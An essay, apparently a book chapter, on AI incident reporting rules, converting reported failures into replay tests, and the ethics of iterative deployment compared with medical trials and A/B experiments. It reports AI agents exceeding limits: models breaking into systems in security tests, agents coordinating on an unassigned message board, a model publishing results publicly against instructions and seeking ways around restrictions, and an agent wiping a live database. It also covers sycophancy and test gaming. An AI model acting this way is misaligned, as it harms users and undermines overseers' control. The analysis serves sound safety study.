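The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply in August 2026. Lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duty to report these systems' failures has little practical effect until those dates.

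California's definition is narrow. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the clause on deceiving the developer excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. The break-ins by Anthropic's models during security tests caused no known injuries, so on a plain reading the company probably did not have to report them under this law. New York has adopted the same definition. An airline's chatbot that misstated refund rules to thousands of people would fall outside all four sets of rules.

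Outsiders have also learned almost nothing from the reports so far, because neither California nor the EU appears to have published any results. Companies report in confidence to California's emergency services office, which is due to publish its first anonymised summary in 2027. Mengesha and colleagues note that EU reports go to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them.

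Self-driving cars show what stronger rules can produce. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and it publishes the reports. Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service, also publishes the miles its cars drive. Together the crash reports and mileage are close to a registry, and no chatbot developer publishes the equivalent. Kusano and colleagues (2025) used them to calculate that in 56.7 million miles Waymo's cars had about 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of road. Most of the researchers work for Waymo, but others can check the calculation because the data is public.

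### Turning an incident into a test

A report can prevent a repeat only if somebody changes a system and checks that the change works. For Air Canada's wrong answer on bereavement fares, a developer could do this in five steps:

1. Rebuild the conditions, including the same model, instructions, policy page and customer's messages, and confirm that the failure happens again.
2. Remove only the suspected cause and confirm that the failure stops.
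3. Write many variants, with different dates, relatives, fares and wording, and set half of them aside.
4. Repair the chatbot using the first half.
5. Run the repaired chatbot several times on the unseen half, and on ordinary questions that it used to answer correctly.

Deciding which variants belong together takes some judgement. Li and colleagues group incidents that the same concrete repair would prevent, which excludes vague advice such as "be more careful". A check that compares every promised refund with the airline's written policy would catch wrong answers about bereavement fares and cancelled flights, so both belong in the same test. If the system handled 300 unseen variants without a failure, the rule of three would suggest a failure rate below 1% for questions of that kind.

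Wang and colleagues carried out the first two steps for many incidents at once. Their system used AI agents to turn press reports into offline tests at $3.28 each. For the deletion of a database by Replit's coding agent, they built a software project whose routine tests wiped the customer database that the live site also used. In the control, the routine tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. Across all 108 offline tests, five current models repeated the reported harm in 18–33% of sessions and in at most 1% of control sessions.

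Current models can still make many of the mistakes that newspapers have already reported. In the study's main runs, the five current models reproduced the harm in 57 of the 108 tests, or 53%. The study's headline figure of 89% needs more caution because it counts a test as reproduced if any model, including older and weaker ones, caused the harm even once. Some of those tests reproduced the harm only after the researchers had adjusted them.

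Press reports also leave gaps, and how the builder fills them affects the result. When a different model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the original tests, the overall rate of harm was almost the same, but the two versions agreed on whether the incident would repeat in only six of the 11. Four of the attacks failed to reproduce until the researchers restored a product detail that the reports had omitted. Fuller reports would help, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asked companies for the chain of events and a root cause analysis.

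Some incidents are too large to reproduce in full offline. Before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's systems, they began coordinating on a message board that nobody had assigned to them. Wang and colleagues reproduced the start of this coordination. Of 35 agents that could not finish their task, 11 asked for help on a message board listed in their settings. When the settings listed a read-only service instead, none of 70 agents did so. The researchers could not reproduce the break-in, which depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's own network.

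The same tests can compare repairs. Wang and colleagues added a warning after each tool's output that named the danger, for example that running the tests would erase the live database. The warnings reduced harm for all five models, and to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that did not mention the danger left harm at 83–98%. But someone has to know about a danger to write the warning, so this result is little evidence about dangers nobody has noticed. Requiring the user to confirm an action prevented all harm in the tests that included it. Checks that looked for particular text in an action did worse because rephrased attacks got past them. A developer who retested only the original wording could have missed this.

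A repair can also block legitimate work. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a tool that replays a recorded failure against new code. In one of its six cases, an agent was asked to trade about $1,000 of shares but sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The repaired version blocked the sale, and the test still passed when harmless parts of the request were reworded.

A developer can rerun such tests on every new model, and Wang and colleagues put the cost of running their whole set at between $0.54 and $47. They have published the tests for anyone to use, so future models may encounter them in training and learn the right answers. A developer would therefore need to keep some variants private to tell whether a model had become more careful or had only memorised the tests.

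## When it is acceptable to learn from users

A developer can build a test from an incident only after it has harmed somebody. OpenAI defends this kind of learning as part of "iterative deployment", which means releasing gradually stronger systems and using what each one reveals to make the next one safer. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that OpenAI once expected AI to change suddenly from solving toy problems to transforming the world, and initially withheld GPT-2 for that reason. The company now expects steady progress, so it wants to "learn from the current system" and argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

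### The argument for iterative deployment

The argument has four premises:

1. Some failures appear only in use.
2. Early harms are small and reversible.
3. Lessons from one system carry over to later ones.
4. Waiting has costs too.

If all four hold, a developer should release its systems gradually and learn from their failures.

OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* describes insights the company "couldn't have gained" without deployment, which supports the claim that some failures appear only in use. But a developer can't know that deployment is necessary until it has tried the alternatives. Calculator hacking, for example, reached users although a replay test would have exposed it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a better example, in which employees were trying out an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods, and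 it misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows whole sessions. It then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the next several weeks. The episode supports learning from use, but it is weaker evidence for learning from the public because the users were a small group of staff. Staff can't replace the public entirely, though, because their coding sessions would show little about how a lonely teenager responds to a chatbot.

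The same episode casts doubt on the claim that early harms are reversible. During an internal test, the model published its results on a public website, although it had been told to share them only inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew them, but outsiders had already seen the method and went on to use it. The method was only a better way to train a small language model. If the model under test had published customers' records instead, withdrawing them would have helped little. In Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI* (2025), Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI's risks, warns that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have fully dealt with them. OpenAI replies that if a model's risks become unacceptable, it may restrict the model to trusted users or release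 only tools that the model has developed. This policy is sensible, but it requires somebody to judge how bad the early harms could be before the release that is supposed to reveal them.

Whether lessons carry over depends on how much the systems change. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Fortune that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes, and that some of OpenAI's new systems could differ significantly from earlier ones. OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive". Its earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but the long-running model often kept looking for a way around it, so experience with the earlier models would have been falsely reassuring. The best counterargument is that procedures carry over better than findings, because a company that has learned to notice a fault, pause access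 and write a new test can do the same for a fault it has never seen.

Waiting to release a product has drawbacks. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition gives people time to adapt and governments time to regulate. Users also go without a useful product during a delay. An opinion piece in The Hill says nobody would take a drug company seriously if it used the same argument to sell a drug with known safety problems. The analogy shows that the drawbacks of waiting do not excuse a developer from testing first. But drug companies do expose people to uncertain risks before approval, in controlled trials. The harm from a delay also depends on what people would use in the meantime. An airline's customers can ask its staff about fares, so they would lose little if the airline tested its chatbot for a few more weeks.

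### Three failures, three different problems

In the case of GPT-4o's flattery, the premise that the failure could appear only in use is false. OpenAI maintains that real use helps it spot subtle changes in tone, but its expert testers had already sensed this one, and prepared conversations could probably have confirmed it. The other premises are better supported, since the company could restore the old model and apply what it learned to later tests.

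The premise that early harms are small and reversible did not hold for the ASR hip implant. Laboratory tests could not fully reproduce years of wear inside a patient, so learning from use was necessary. But the harm spread widely before anyone could see it, and repairing it required another operation.

Even a very small release may be too large if a failure can't be undone. Suppose a model can give instructions for a devastating attack, and one user in a million would carry it out. A rollout to 1% of 100 million users would reach a million people, with a 63% chance of including at least one such user. A staged rollout limits harm that grows with the number of failures, but here a single failure could lead to a devastating attack, and restoring the old model would not erase the instructions. Lessons for later systems are also worth much less if the first failure is a catastrophe. Waiting has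 drawbacks too, but a developer can end a delay at any time. Developers should therefore rely on methods that keep the dangerous outputs from the public, and hold the model back if those methods can't establish whether it is safe to release.

### What medicine requires before exposing people

Medical researchers also expose people to harms they can't fully predict, but under much stricter rules. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (Van de Poel, 2015) compares three sets of these rules: the Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, the international Declaration of Helsinki, and the US government's Common Rule.

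Informed consent means that people learn what the experiment involves, agree freely and may leave. Researchers should also be uncertain which option is better, a condition called equipoise. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) notes that many ethicists would reject a trial that gave some patients a treatment already known to be worse than the usual care. Consent is still necessary when experts are uncertain. For example, doctors once did not know whether removing the whole breast or only the tumour was more effective against cancer, but many women would still have had a strong preference.

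An independent committee reviews the plan, because the researchers have an interest in going ahead. Large trials usually also have stopping rules, set in advance, that define which results would end the trial early. Without such a rule, researchers can easily find a reason to continue. Checking the data too often can also mislead them. If a team looks at the data five times and stops at the first difference that passes the usual 5% test, it has about a 14% chance of declaring a difference between two identical treatments.

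Meyer and colleagues point out that neither law nor ethics always requires consent for a minimal-risk medical trial that compares treatments already in use.

Ordinary product releases have few of these protections. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that social media companies do not ask users to consent to A/B tests and rarely tell them. The risk is usually minimal, as when a company compares two ways of wording a message. But *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* says that technology companies follow people for much less time than most medical trials need, so they may miss harm that develops slowly.

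### Facebook's experiment on emotions

The best-known dispute over such tests concerns a study that Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic colleagues published in 2014. For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the news feeds of randomly selected users. The study covered 689,003 people. Those who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts.

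Facebook treated users' acceptance of its general data policy as consent. It did not tell them about the experiment, so they could not refuse. Cornell University, where one of the researchers worked, decided that its ethics committee did not have to review the project because Facebook had run it for its own purposes. The journal later published a statement of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out.

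*Ethics of Experimentation*, by the blogger jefftk, points out that Facebook wanted to investigate a common worry that friends' happy posts make people feel left out. The answer was genuinely uncertain, so the question was defensible. The average effect was also tiny, although the effect on a few people could have been larger. But Facebook treated its subjects poorly, since it could have asked for volunteers or at least told people afterwards.

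### The EU's rules on real-world testing

The EU's AI Act sets much stricter terms for companies that want to test certain high-risk systems on people before putting them on the market. activeMind.legal's *Article 60* requires the company to submit a test plan to a national authority for approval, which is usually assumed if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. A test may last six months and can be extended once for six more. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. After a serious incident, the company must fix the problem immediately, or suspend or end the test.

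Test participants must give informed consent, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61* lists what they must be told first, including how to have a decision reversed. They can leave at any time without giving a reason. Police tests don't require consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but they must not have any negative effect on the people involved.

| Protection | Clinical trial | Ordinary A/B test | EU real-world test |
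|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Normally specific and informed | Usually only general terms of service | Specific and informed, except in some police tests |
| Genuine uncertainty | Expected | Optional | Not an explicit condition |
| Independent review | Ethics committee | None required | National authority |
| Stopping | Rules set in advance | Company's choice | Time limit, and suspension if a serious problem remains |

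In 2026 the EU extended these rules to more AI built into regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*. They still would not cover most releases that affect ordinary chatbot users, because they concern tests of high-risk systems before a product goes on sale. A general airline chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, and a staged rollout is usually already a release. Most duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 or later, so until then a company could presumably avoid the testing rules by releasing the system without the test. The requirement for reversible decisions works for a system that ranks job applicants, since an employer can ignore the ranking, but it works less well for a chatbot, since nobody can reverse months of a user's emotional dependence on it.

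### Van de Poel's conditions

Van de Poel, a philosopher of technology, argues that releasing any technology with little operating experience is an experiment on society, even if nobody calls it one. He thinks individual consent is often the wrong rule for such experiments. The people affected may be hard to identify, and nobody can inform them of risks that are still unknown. Requiring everyone's consent would also let one person block something that benefits many others.

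He proposes 16 conditions instead, based on the principles behind medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's choices and treating them fairly. The table applies some of the main conditions to an airline's new chatbot.

| Condition | What the airline could do |
|---|---|
| No other reasonable way to learn | Finish red-team exercises, replay tests and a shadow deployment first |
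| Contain risks and scale up deliberately | Start with 1% of customers and let only staff issue refunds |
| Be able and willing to stop | Keep the old chatbot running and set a complaint threshold in advance |
| Inform people and let them withdraw | Say that the chatbot is new and offer a human instead |
| Get approval from a democratically legitimate body | Submit the release procedure to a regulator |
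| Protect vulnerable people | Send bereaved customers to staff at first |
| Reverse harm or compensate for it | Honour any fare that the chatbot wrongly promises |

Most of this would be cheap. Van de Poel's doubts about consent are also less serious here, because the airline knows who is using the chatbot and can show them a notice. The notice would make the test a little less realistic, since customers who know the chatbot is new may check its answers more carefully. The notice still seems worthwhile, but the airline should expect more customers to be misled once it removes the notice.

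Democratic approval is harder because a regulator could not examine every weekly update, but it could approve the procedure and check that the company follows it. The condition that people can reasonably expect some social benefit is also weak. Van de Poel does not require benefits to outweigh risks, because nobody knows the risks well enough to compare them. Almost any commercial product could meet this condition, so the conditions on containment and stopping must provide most of the protection.

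Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions*, make the framework more practical for schools by matching safeguards to how independently a system operates. They recommend gradual testing when a teacher stays in control, and would require it once the teacher sometimes hands oversight to the system. An airline could apply lighter checks to a chatbot that drafts replies for staff than to an agent that cancels bookings.

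### Why people object to experiments

A company that may give everyone either of two versions should arguably also be allowed to give each version to half of them and compare the results, but Meyer and colleagues found that many people object to this. In 16 studies with 5,873 participants, they described a decision and asked participants to rate how appropriate it was from 1 to 5. In the first study, a hospital director wanted to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Printing the precautions on doctors' badges scored 3.9, and putting them on posters scored 4.4. Randomly assigning patients to one or the other to see which worked better scored 2.7.

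In the four experiments where the researchers analysed people's explanations, 18% of those judging a test complained about missing consent or notice. Fewer than 1% of those judging a policy applied to everyone did so, although nobody in that scenario had consented either. Health professionals reacted much as the public did.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argue that people dislike particular policies, not experiments. If 30% of guests cannot eat dairy and another 30% cannot eat peanuts, a dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each unacceptable to 30%, but serving one or the other at random is unacceptable to 60%. They reanalysed seven of the nine scenarios by estimating how people would have rated their less preferred policy. The experiments scored 3.48 and the less preferred policies 3.44, so the aversion to experiments disappeared.

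Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, addressed this objection by asking 1,955 people to rate both policies and the test. In four of five scenarios, people rated the test lower on average than their own less preferred policy. About 24% of participants objected to the test but to neither policy. The aversion therefore seems real but far from universal, since 37% ranked the test as the best option. A later team failed to find it in several altered versions of the studies. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the team did reproduce the original result, and had changed too many things at once to show why the effect disappeared in the altered versions.

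Heck and colleagues found the stronger effect in four of their five scenarios. The exception, which was about the design of self-driving cars, is the closest of the five to an AI release, so these studies are only weak evidence that people would object to a staged rollout of a chatbot.

The objection to a random comparison is unsound when both versions are acceptable and nobody has reason to prefer one. Each person then gets a version that the company could properly have given to everyone, and the comparison may reveal that one is worse. Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* quotes Meyer's concern that without experiments, decisions rest on the intuitions of whoever runs the company. But people are right to object if the company already has good evidence that one version is worse, or if it keeps people on that version after the answer is clear. Anyone who thinks that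 neither version should go out without consent should also demand consent for a full release, which exposes more people and often teaches the company less.

### Whether intention matters

A developer can release a system because it expects people to benefit, and watch for failures as a precaution, or it can release the system mainly to see how it fails. If two developers with these different motives expose the same number of people, with the same safeguards, a customer who loses money when a chatbot fails is no better off because its developer hoped it would work.

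For jefftk, motive can decide whether an experiment is acceptable. In *Ethics of Experimentation*, he accepts Facebook's stated reason for changing the news feed, but says it would have been wrong to favour sad posts because the company enjoyed making people miserable. Many people would also find it disrespectful to use customers as test subjects without telling them, even if the risk were no greater. This is a good reason to disclose the purpose. It's much less clear that the complaint still applies once people know the purpose and agree.

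In practice, intention also affects when a developer stops. In the earlier example of harm before a rollback, a developer that raised the alarm at the fifth report would do so after about 50 failures. A developer that wanted to measure the failure rate to within 20% would need about 96 reports, or about 960 failures at the same reporting rate, so it would have a reason to let the harm continue. An independently enforced stopping rule would make both stop at the fifth report, so their intentions would matter much less. If the safeguards are the same, intention alone seems a poor reason to allow one release and forbid the other.

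American research rules give more weight to purpose. They define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, so they might not cover the hospital's comparison of badges and posters if it counts as "quality improvement". *Ethical considerations when companies study and fail to study their customers* notes that the rules also don't cover some of what companies do to learn about their customers. As a result, a company may face more scrutiny for a careful experiment it publishes than for a riskier change it hardly studies. It would make more sense to base the level of review on how many people could be harmed, and how badly.

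### People who never chose the system

Consent from users can't justify risks to other people. In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across the road. She had not agreed to take part in a test. Arizona's governor had publicly welcomed Uber's tests, which partly meets van de Poel's condition of democratic approval. But his support did not make the car or its supervision safe.

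jefftk (2019), in *Experiments and Consent*, answers critics of such tests by pointing out that most fields outside medicine and academia do not require informed consent for experiments. That is true, but it only describes what organisations usually do. A stronger defence is that nobody can ask every pedestrian, and that self-driving cars may eventually prevent many deaths. The defence works only if the test adds little to the danger pedestrians already face from ordinary traffic. A possible benefit to future pedestrians can't make up for a much higher risk to the people on the road today.

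AI agents create the same problem on a larger scale. If 10,000 people in a canary group have agents that each email 50 different strangers a day, the release could affect 500,000 outsiders on its first day. The developer should base the size of the release on how many people the agents can reach, not just how many use them, and require the user's approval before an agent contacts strangers or changes anything that belongs to them.

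Outsiders also need a simple way to report harm and claim compensation. Under the EU's testing rules, the company remains liable under existing law for damage caused during a test. But people can't make a claim unless they know an AI system was involved. Even Moffatt, who knew which chatbot had given the wrong answer, had to go to a tribunal. Somebody who gets a false message from a stranger's agent may not know which company to complain to, so the message should identify the agent's developer and list where to report a problem.
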